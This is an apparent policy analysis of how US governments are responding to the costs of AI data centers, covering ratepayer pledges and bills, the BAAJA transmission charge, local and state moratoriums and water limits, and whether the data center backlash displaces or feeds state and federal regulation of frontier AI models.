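Even new plants may not fully offset the increase in households' costs. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, gas plants beside the data centers removed less than half of that increase. McNees estimates that solar panels and batteries could supply 30 to 60 percent of a large data center's electricity at today's prices. Data centers that still rely on the grid for backup need to pay for that backup too.

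Reducing power use during peak hours can be cheaper than building a power plant. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that companies make data centers flexible enough to reduce their demand. If a data center can reliably switch off 125 megawatts during the peak hours of the year, the grid needs at least 125 megawatts less capacity. FERC has approved a service of this type for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. The service is "non-firm", which means the operator can interrupt it when the grid is short of power. Regulators still have to make sure that flexible data centers pay their share of transmission costs.

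On-site power can make things worse for a data center's neighbors. A gas plant beside the data center may spare millions of households a few dollars a month on their electricity bills while adding noise and exhaust for the few hundred nearest ones. It would pass the three tests when applied to electricity prices but fail them when applied to air pollution.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising not to pass on the cost of powering their data centers to other electricity customers. According to congress.wiki, a Senate resolution introduced that month describes the companies as accepting separate electricity rates and paying for power plants and lines whether or not they use the power.

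The pledge covers the right cost and many of the right companies, but it is not binding. McNees calls a pledge without enforcement "a press release". In a paper, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee calls the commitment "just a promise" and asks exactly how the companies will pay. The pledge also doesn't cover developers that haven't signed it, including many that build data centers to rent out.

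The pledge could still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to pay for its own power will find it awkward to oppose a tariff that requires it to. Latitude Media describes the new utility tariffs as essentially binding versions of the pledge.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have made part of the pledge a federal standard. Under the standard, a utility's rates for a large user would have to recover the "full, incremental cost" of serving it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. For data centers that need 100 megawatts or more, that cost includes new power plants, transmission lines and local wires, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*.

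But states would only have to *consider* the standard, with one year to start and two years to finish, and could then reject it. In July, the committee also narrowed the bill to data centers, as E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports. The narrower bill responds better to voters' anger but addresses cost shifting slightly less well, because a steel mill that needs a new power line can also shift the cost onto its neighbors.

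The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. The next day, the Ohio Republican Jon Husted asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. Punchbowl News, quoted in *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026), wrote that Democrats had to choose between blocking a bill that nearly every House Democrat had supported and giving Husted a victory on the main issue of his reelection campaign.

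On September 30, a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, with 57 votes for and 43 against, three short of the 60 it needed. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), the Republican leader, John Thune, called the bill common sense and accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless" and wanted the law to make data centers cover their own costs.

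The timing helped the Democrats, but the bill was weak. Every state could have complied fully by considering the standard and rejecting it, which would have left everyone's electricity bills unchanged. The legislation might still have pushed reluctant regulators to open a case, and it covered local wires and power plants as well as transmission. It has not become law, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

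### The energy law of December 2026

The Democrats who blocked the voluntary bill soon got a mandatory one, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It mainly speeds up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines, but it also changes who pays for transmission. Heinrich was one of its four Senate sponsors, according to ACEG (2026), a group that campaigns for a bigger grid.

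The Senate passed BAAJA 62 to 33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor (MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026)). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 (MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026)), and Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026)).

Under the law, certain "computational-load" customers must pay the transmission costs that utilities incur for them, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that utilities have to charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. They estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion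 more than under the old policy. The estimate comes from the consulting firm Grid Strategies and predates the Senate vote, so it is a forecast of how the bill would work.

BAAJA passes all three tests on transmission, but it does less directly about wholesale energy and capacity costs, which can be just as large. A transmission charge recovers none of the $29.4 billion in capacity costs that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers. However, BAAJA offers states a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", an optional set of further protections.

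The permitting changes could lower wholesale prices by making it easier to build power plants and power lines. That would help ratepayers without charging data centers anything, but it will take years, and construction also depends on the supply of gas turbines and transformers, which faster reviews do not increase. Cheaper and more plentiful power may also attract more data centers. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes the law as a major boost to the AI boom.

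The law may also make other complaints worse. Environmental groups told the Associated Press that it weakens safeguards and makes it harder for communities to challenge energy projects. A family may therefore pay less for transmission but find it harder to stop a gas plant near its home. The Senate passed the law without taking up a proposal by Oregon's two Democratic senators to ban data centers on public lands.

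BAAJA partly contradicts the claim that the backlash produces rules that don't address the costs people complain about. Anger over electricity prices probably helped get the transmission charge into the law. But the sponsors had introduced the bill before the midterms, and energy companies had wanted faster permits for years. The energy companies' support may explain why a binding charge on some of the world's richest companies passed so easily.

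### Federal rules for connecting large users

Much now depends on FERC, which has to turn the law into detailed rules. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the commission's main question is how to prioritize all its new work.

FERC had already begun work on the terms for connecting large users. In June 2026 it issued "show cause" orders to grid operators, according to NACo, an association of counties. These orders tell operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order to PJM did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network. Connecting data centers faster without a rule for dividing the costs could benefit them at other customers' expense. BAAJA's transmission charge addresses at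 least part of this objection.

Paying for new power plants is a separate problem. In October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether each planned data center opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled, so that PJM can assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). That would address the cost of capacity for data centers that never open, if someone has signed a contract to pay for it.

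The GRID Act, a stricter proposal from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would guarantee that data centers don't raise consumers' rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). Existing data centers that use the grid would have to apply for a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". The Energy Department would then study each one's effect on capacity charges and wholesale prices, according to the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026).

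A tariff can't cover these costs, so the bill has the most ambitious target of any federal proposal. It would also be the hardest to apply, because economists still disagree about how much all data centers together have raised prices, and the Energy Department would have to determine how much a single one has. Hawley was one of two Republican senators who voted against BAAJA.

| Measure | Costs it covers | Binding on data centers? | Status in early December 2026 |
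|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Power for the seven companies' data centers | No | Signed March 4 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | New plants, transmission and local wires | Only if a state adopts the standard | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| GRID Act | Any effect on consumers' rates | Yes | Proposed in February, not law |
| BAAJA | Transmission | Yes | Law since December 3 |
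| FERC's June orders | Terms for connecting large users | Through grid operators' rules | Issued, with cost sharing in PJM disputed |

### Repealing state tax breaks

Many politicians who want data centers to pay for the power they need also want to end the sales tax exemptions that 36 states give them. Repeal has been difficult even where legislatures supported it. Georgia's governor vetoed a two-year suspension of the state's exemption in 2024, and Ohio's governor vetoed a repeal in 2025.

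Repeal answers the complaint that taxpayers are subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. For that complaint it is well targeted, as long as the companies still build. A 6 percent sales tax on the roughly $27 billion of computing equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would come to

$27 billion × 6% ≈ $1.6 billion

or about 4 percent of the cost of the campus. Bahar and Wright's findings suggest that the largest operators might well pay that for a good site, while companies that rent out space in data centers might leave.

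The main economic objection to ending the exemption is that sales taxes are supposed to fall on consumers. Many states exempt factory machinery because taxing both the machinery and the product it makes would tax the same thing twice. By that logic, a state that ends the exemption for data centers but keeps it for factories treats data centers worse than other businesses.

Repealing the sales tax exemption for data centers doesn't directly lower electricity bills, because a data center that pays sales tax on its computers uses as much power as one that doesn't. If the tax leads a company to build in Ohio instead of Virginia, the capacity price may hardly change, because both states are in the PJM power market.

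A state could use the new revenue to compensate ratepayers. Virginia's exemption costs about $215 per resident a year, more than twice the cost per resident that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers in the 2028/29 capacity auction. But only Virginians would get the rebate, and families in Ohio and Maryland would still pay the higher capacity price.

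## Moratoriums and bans: do they remove the costs people object to?

A moratorium stops construction in one place, which spares that place the costs of a data center but also denies it the benefits. It does not change what a data center pays for power. If the company builds elsewhere, the costs move there, and some of them can still reach the original place through the power grid. A moratorium therefore helps more if it covers the whole area that bears the costs.

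### Town and county pauses

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Counts of local restrictions vary widely, partly because some include zoning rules and other limits short of a moratorium. Miklian's total of 603 is one of the highest, while Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) mentions at least 100 localities with moratoriums.

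Brookings found in July that most places had chosen temporary pauses over longer bans, though the terms of a pause can still be severe. Oldham County, Kentucky, stopped accepting applications until it writes new rules, and set no end date. It also dropped a planned exemption for companies that had already applied, and the developer of a 100-megawatt project abandoned its plans there, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

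Local restrictions have so far delayed little construction. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in areas with moratoriums, but that only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the others had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium ended. These estimates exclude projects that companies never proposed because a county would not allow them.

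The restrictions also cover little land. Michigan's nearly 50 local bans together cover an area the size of Rhode Island, according to CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*. That is 2 or 3 percent of Michigan.

### State pauses

New York became the first state to pause large data centers on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had ruled out a moratorium in May but later made it central to her reelection campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). Her executive order covers data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency must hold their permit applications until officials finish studying how data centers affect energy, water, air and noise.

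The order leaves developers several ways to keep building. It does not apply to local permits or to routine state permits that involve no discretion. *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay under 50 megawatts. Two 49-megawatt data centers on separate sites would escape the order, though together they would use nearly as much power as a single 100-megawatt one.

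On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted data center approvals until the state had audited every data center that wanted to connect to its main grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The August order could delay about 300 large projects but left out many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

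| Measure | What it stops | How long | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Discretionary state environmental permits, from 50 megawatts | Until the state finishes its study, or about a year | Applications complete by July 14; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites |
| New York bill, passed in June but not yet signed | State permits, from 20 megawatts | One year | Smaller data centers |
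| Texas orders | Grid approvals and state environmental permits | Until the governor reopens them | Many projects outside the orders |
| Oregon freeze | Use of state land; air and water-discharge permits | Until July 1, 2027 | Private sites that already have permits |
| Maine bill, vetoed | Permits for large data centers | Until November 2027 | No exemption for a project with strong local support, which led to the veto |
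| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, proposed | AI data centers above 20 megawatts and sites that develop or run AI at scale | Until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Smaller or conventional data centers |

New York's stricter bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Besides the pause, the bill would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

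The November elections could make state pauses much more important than local ones. Nine states with 41 percent of the country's planned data center capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause (Thomas 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). Data centers already under construction are less exposed to these pauses.

Most of these governors have set conditions for lifting the pause. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes "real protections". She also wants companies to hire union labor and stop using secrecy agreements, and the law to protect household bills. In Ohio, Amy Acton would make companies hire union workers, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Keisha Lance Bottoms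 of Georgia has called for a pause on all new data center construction.

These promises may be hard to carry out. The Texas legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Republicans still control its Senate, so Hinojosa will need a deal with them to pass new rules. If the pause lasts until such rules take effect in late summer, it will have lasted close to a year. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply almost 30 percent of the data center capacity that the United States adds in 2028, so a delay there would matter far more than most county bans.

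### The federal bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause AI data centers nationwide. It would cover data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts and use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale.

The pause would last until Congress passes AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as Brookings quotes the bill. A data center that paid for all its own power, made no noise and used no water would still have to wait. The bill is poorly targeted as a response to electricity costs, because a company cannot end the pause by removing those costs, but its sponsors have wider aims than cheaper electricity.

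The bill has gained little support in Congress. Some Democrats and most Republicans worry that a pause would help China overtake the United States in AI.

### A one-gigawatt data center moves to the next county

Suppose that Adams County bans a one-gigawatt data center and the company builds it in Baker County instead. Both counties are invented. Each has 30,000 households, and both belong to a capacity market that buys 138,000 megawatts, about as much as PJM. The data center pays $60 million a year in property tax and covers the cost of its own power lines, but it raises the capacity price by $10 per megawatt-day:

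$10 × 138,000 megawatts × 365 days ≈ $504 million a year across the market

$10 × 0.002 megawatts × 365 days = $7.30 a year for a home that accounts for 2 kilowatts

| | Adams, if it allows the data center | Adams, if it bans the data center | Baker, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes that can hear it | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Farmland lost | 1,000 acres | 0 | 1,000 acres |
| Property tax per household | $2,000 a year | $0 | $2,000 a year |
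| Added electricity cost per home | $7.30 a year | $7.30 a year | $7.30 a year |

The ban gives residents of the 300 nearest homes in Adams what they wanted. In this example, it also reduces the number of people who hear the data center, because fewer people live near the new site. But the company could just as easily have moved to a more crowded place, or to a poorer county that could not afford to fight it.

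But the ban doesn't lower electricity bills. Every household in Adams pays the $7.30 with or without it. By refusing the data center, the county also gives up tax revenue worth $2,000 per household, more than 270 times the charge. A resident who objected only to higher bills would have been better off with the data center in Adams.

A real ban could help ratepayers more than this. If the company takes two years to find another site and the grid operator removes the project from its forecast, customers across the market save about $1 billion. The company might also leave the region. But PJM's last three auctions hit the price cap, so one fewer data center might not have lowered the price.

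Some rejected projects reappear nearby, as Tract's did near Phoenix. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, argues in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that investment relocates when communities refuse it. A few examples cannot show how often this happens, but demand for computing does not depend on any one county, so companies have a strong reason to look for another site.

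### When a whole state refuses

A state ban has the same weakness if the state shares its power market with others. If Ohio bans the data center and the company builds in Pennsylvania, Ohio's households still pay the higher PJM capacity price. Ohio also loses the tax revenue and construction work.

New York and Texas are different because each has its own grid operator. If New York turns away a data center that then goes to Pennsylvania, most of the extra cost falls on PJM's customers instead of New Yorkers. A statewide pause can therefore protect the state's ratepayers, though partly at the expense of people in other states.

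Companies will have other places to build. After the election, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

Refusing a data center can also raise bills if the utility has spare capacity. In the earlier example, a ban would cost each household the $33 a year that the data center would have saved it. If capacity were scarce, a ban would instead prevent a $74 increase.

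When capacity is scarce, a ban that covers the whole power market can remove the demand that raises wholesale prices, which a large-load tariff cannot do. This is the strongest economic argument for a broad pause, but it applies only until enough new power plants are built.

### A national ban and construction abroad

A national ban would cover every American power market, so developers could no longer avoid it by moving to another state. Wholesale power prices would be lower than if the new data centers were built. But customers could still have to pay for power plants and lines that utilities had already started building to serve those data centers.

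Companies would build some data centers abroad instead, mainly those that train models and don't need to be near users. This would not make laptops cheaper, because data centers everywhere compete with laptop makers for the same memory chips. Nor would it protect American jobs from AI, since an employer in Ohio can use a model that runs in Canada.

A national ban on new data centers would cost the United States less income than the size of the spending boom suggests, because most of the money goes to imports. The ban could also make AI's gains more concentrated, because existing data centers would become more valuable and the largest technology companies own many of them.

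Singapore paused approvals of new data centers in 2019 and reopened applications in 2022 with strict efficiency standards. In 2023 it chose four operators to build about 80 megawatts in total. The new projects were more efficient, but much of the construction went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which grew into one of Southeast Asia's largest data center hubs. Johor then faced its own worries about power and water.

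### Bans to save water

Moving data centers can work better for water than for electricity, because water shortages are mostly local. Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. In its 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023. US public water systems withdraw about 39 billion gallons a day, so a year of data center cooling took less than half a day's supply. The power plants supplying the data centers consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centers themselves, often far away.

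The national total says little about a small town. A 100-megawatt data center could consume roughly 530,000 gallons a day, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. An average American home uses about 300 gallons, so

530,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 1,800 homes

The data center would add less than half a percent to household water demand in a city with 400,000 homes, but more than a third in a town with 5,000. In The Dalles, a small Oregon city, Google's data centers used 29 percent of the city's water in 2021.

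Where and when data centers use water matters as much as the amount. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in areas with high water stress. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water in hot weather, when supplies may be low. But the effect depends on the land's previous use. In Arizona, 100 acres of irrigated alfalfa need roughly 530,000 gallons a day, so a data center that replaces a large alfalfa farm could reduce local water use.

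A ban is easiest to justify where the local water supply is small or already overused. If a ban in Adams County moves a data center to Baker County, it removes most of the harm when Adams is dry and Baker has plenty of water, but none when both counties pump from the same aquifer.

A limit on water use would usually be better targeted than a ban. A town could require a data center to use treated wastewater or a closed cooling system that recirculates its water. But closed systems that cool the water with air tend to need more electricity, so a rule that protects the local water supply could slightly raise regional power costs. Colorado has considered requiring developers to estimate their direct and indirect water use, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*.

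Changing the cooling system may not win residents over. Iceotope reports that local governments still reject projects that include closed-loop cooling and noise limits. Residents may not trust the developer's promises, or water use may have been only one of several objections.

### The case for a pause

The best defense of a moratorium is that it gives officials time to write better rules. A small county may never have reviewed a billion-dollar project, and once it has approved one, new rules may come too late. On this view, we should judge a moratorium by the rules that follow it.

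New York's order requires officials to use the pause to draft terms for community payments, consider making data centers help pay for grid improvements and new clean power, and review the rules on water withdrawals. By December 31, 2026, they must also hold a technical conference on connecting large users, and by February 12, 2027, they must publish a proposal, according to DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, the law firm Hodgson Russ says the resulting rules may affect data centers more than the pause itself.

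Brookings argues that officials have to use a pause to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring companies and residents together. Without that work, a pause mostly postpones the dispute. It can also create a rush when it ends. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* warns that delayed projects could crowd the queue for grid connections, and that lawsuits over the order are likely.

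The second defense is that refusing permission strengthens a community's bargaining position. Suppose building in Baker would cost the company $200 million more than building in Adams. If Adams can credibly refuse, the company should be willing to offer it up to $200 million in extra benefits or protections. If Baker also adopts a moratorium and the next site costs $500 million more than Adams, Adams can ask for up to $500 million. Bans can therefore strengthen one another, even if each alone only moves a data center to a neighboring county.

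This works only if the county would accept a good offer. A permanent ban rules out negotiation, and a company facing an indefinite pause may leave, as the developer in Oldham County did. A county also bargains for its own residents, so it might win money for a school or a wider strip of trees around the site, but it has little reason to bargain for electricity customers in the next state.

There is still little evidence that pauses lead to better terms. Amazon and Google have begun to give up secrecy agreements, and developers increasingly expect to pay for the infrastructure they need, according to Barkin and colleagues. Those concessions fit the bargaining argument, but lawsuits, elections and new state laws were also putting pressure on companies to make them. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for a proposed data center, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities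 have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That is a little over $50 per resident, and it is unclear whether the threat of a pause contributed to the deal.

Governments can also impose strict terms on data centers without a moratorium. According to McGuireWoods, Pennsylvania requires data centers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and meet binding environmental standards, and it issues state permits only if the local government consents. A town can therefore block a data center without preventing other towns from accepting one.

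The last defense of a ban is that it may be the only power a town has. A town council cannot set electricity prices, change PJM's auctions or tax a technology company's profits, but it can withhold local permission, which Holmes considers a source of bargaining power. This defense is largely true for regional costs, but towns usually have more precise tools for local ones. Many now require noise studies, air monitoring, and a minimum distance from homes and schools, according to Tech Policy Press. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for opponents of data centers, adds that local governments can reject applications that do not meet their goals. Such rules can remove most of the noise and still let the town collect the tax, if it has the staff to enforce them.

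### Dublin's restrictions

Ireland offers a longer test than any American moratorium. Its data centers, clustered around Dublin, used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The grid operator, EirGrid, feared shortages. In November 2021 the energy regulator told it to judge applications for new data centers by where they would be, whether they could generate their own power and whether they would cut demand when supplies were tight. EirGrid then indicated it was unlikely to connect any more data centers in the Dublin area until 2028.

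Data centers that already had connections or contracts kept expanding despite the restrictions, and their share of electricity use reached 22 percent in 2024. Some developers turned to the gas network to generate power on site, which got around the shortage of grid connections but still produced emissions. We cannot easily tell how the restrictions affected household bills, because gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

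But the pause did lead to new rules. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again and required new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they request. After a transition period of several years, they must also meet 80 percent of their yearly demand with additional Irish renewable power. The first requirement directly addresses the capacity shortage, which most American tariffs address only indirectly. Critics object that many of the generators will burn gas.

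Ireland's experience supports the argument that a pause can allow time for better rules, though the rules took four years. It supports local bans less strongly. The regulator covered the whole country, so a data center could not avoid its policy by moving to the next county, and it could set the terms on which companies returned. A local council had neither power. When South Dublin's councillors voted in 2022 to keep new data centers out of their area, the national government ordered them to reverse the ban.

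## What the fight over data centers does to regulation of AI itself

Rules about data centers cover where companies build them, how much noise they make, how much water they use and who pays for their power. Rules about AI cover the models. They can require a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a bank's computers, or to report serious incidents to the government. The two kinds of rules hardly overlap. A data center that is quiet and has its own power plant can still run a dangerous model, and a county's ban on data centers does not change what a model in another state can do.

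The fight over data centers could hinder or help regulation of AI models. According to the *displacement hypothesis*, anger over data centers uses up attention that voters and legislators would otherwise give to AI's other risks. According to the *carry-over hypothesis*, people who start by opposing a data center go on to supply the votes and alliances needed to regulate AI.

If the fight over data centers displaces regulation of AI itself, we would expect politicians and companies to make concessions on data centers but not on rules for AI models. If the opposition carries over to AI itself, we would expect rules on models to advance after opposition to data centers grows, and the same people to campaign on both issues.

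### The argument for displacement

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local opponents but suspect that AI companies are happy to have the fight be about data centers. The companies can lose many early proposals, some of which they would never have built, and still win the large projects that matter to them. The market for business software alone is about twice as large as this year's spending on data centers. The companies also hope to take over much of the work in law, teaching and medicine, and blocking a data center in one town does not prevent that.

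Demand for data centers may also fall if people can run smaller models on their own phones and computers. A movement organized against data centers would then lose its target, while AI companies might keep their influence over politics and the economy.

Schneier and Sanders think that data centers distract people from the companies' power and wealth, not from the danger that AI could escape human control. They regard much of the campaigning about "AI safety" as marketing. Someone who fears a catastrophe could agree that data centers are a distraction but disagree about what deserves attention instead. Schneier and Sanders also hope the opposition to data centers will lead to broader action on AI, and their essay calls it a "starting point" for taxes on AI computing, state rules on AI and publicly controlled models.

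Public opinion has shown little sign of either. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose, but people became no more or less likely to expect harm from AI.

### Three states regulated frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a softer version, which cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

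From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for such reports. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

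The backlash against data centers cannot explain how the AI laws in California and New York began. Both states acted before most of the rise in opposition that Heatmap's polls recorded. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bill, and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's, mainly cited catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Neither law makes data centers pay for power.

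The Illinois law fits carry-over better, because the governor signed it when opposition was already high. But it resembles the two earlier laws, so Illinois might have passed it without that opposition. The law is also evidence against displacement, since Illinois added the audits during the backlash.

Hochul's record is harder to interpret. In December 2025 she weakened a law on AI models, and in July 2026 she paused large data centers. She may have been responding to voters who cared more about data centers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026), when she announced the pause she cited the data centers' environmental and economic impacts rather than the risks of the models.

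### Which bills became law

Legislators have introduced many bills on both data centers and AI itself. In Virginia alone, they introduced more than 60 bills on data centers in 2026 (Tran, 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

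| Level of government | Rules on data centers | Rules on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Towns and counties | 603 restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026 | No practical power over how companies develop models |
| States | Pauses in New York, Texas and Oregon, and special electricity prices in several states | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Congress | A binding charge for transmission, law since December 3, 2026 | No comprehensive law |

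There are far more rules on data centers than on AI itself, but this is weak evidence that the fight over data centers is displacing regulation of AI. Town councils decide what people can build but have no say in how companies train AI models, so a council that spent a year on data centers could not have used that time to pass a law on AI testing.

Congress is a fairer test, because it could have regulated both data centers and AI itself. Early in 2026, it was reluctant to act on data centers too, according to E&E News. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, proposed around that time, would have kept data center costs off the bills of households and small businesses. By December, Congress had made data centers pay for transmission but still had not passed a general law on how companies must test frontier models.

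This fits displacement, though there are other explanations. Republicans and Democrats broadly agree that families should not pay for a data center's power lines, and energy companies wanted the faster permits in the same law. The parties agree much less about who should regulate models. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before, but thought regulation could take a while.

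### The federal attempt to override state laws

Part of the disagreement is over whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption provision from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried again with an executive order that asked advisers to draft recommendations for a national law, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

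The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and argues that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". It also opposes any new federal agency to regulate AI. But states could still use their zoning laws to decide where companies put data centers.

In the same document, under a heading about protecting communities, the White House asks Congress to ensure that new AI data centers do not raise households' electricity costs. It cites the pledge that seven technology companies had signed two weeks earlier. Taken literally, the request goes further than the pledge, because it would cover higher wholesale prices as well as the cost of new plants and lines. The framework does not explain how Congress could prevent those increases.

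In New York, such a law could override much of the RAISE Act while leaving towns free to refuse data centers. Hochul's statewide pause is less certain to survive, because it relies on environmental permits rather than zoning. People angry about their bills and neighborhoods would get a promise and keep their local powers, but the state would lose its say over how companies develop AI. This is the best evidence that politicians might accept limits on data centers in order to shield AI models from regulation.

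The White House had political reasons to concede. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes the pledge as an attempt to deal with the public's biggest grievances at their source. But Trump had been trying to override state AI laws well before the pledge, so the backlash explains the pledge to ratepayers better than it explains the override.

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading AI companies would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).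 An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

No general override had become law by early December, but the next Congress may revive the idea. Democrats will hold at most 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 they need to pass most bills without Republicans, and Trump can veto what they pass. A federal standard for testing models will therefore need Republican votes, and Republicans may ask for an override in return.

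### What AI money bought in the elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to shape the rules by influencing who got elected, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on ads but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

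The money came mostly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal ones exist, according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Separately, super PACs with money from Meta prepared to spend $65 million on candidates for state office, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

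Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that industry leaders are spending so much because the local movement could shape national AI policy. That may explain some later donations, but the founders of Leading the Future were worried about rules on models from the start. The group launched in August 2025, before most of the rise in opposition, and chose Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports.

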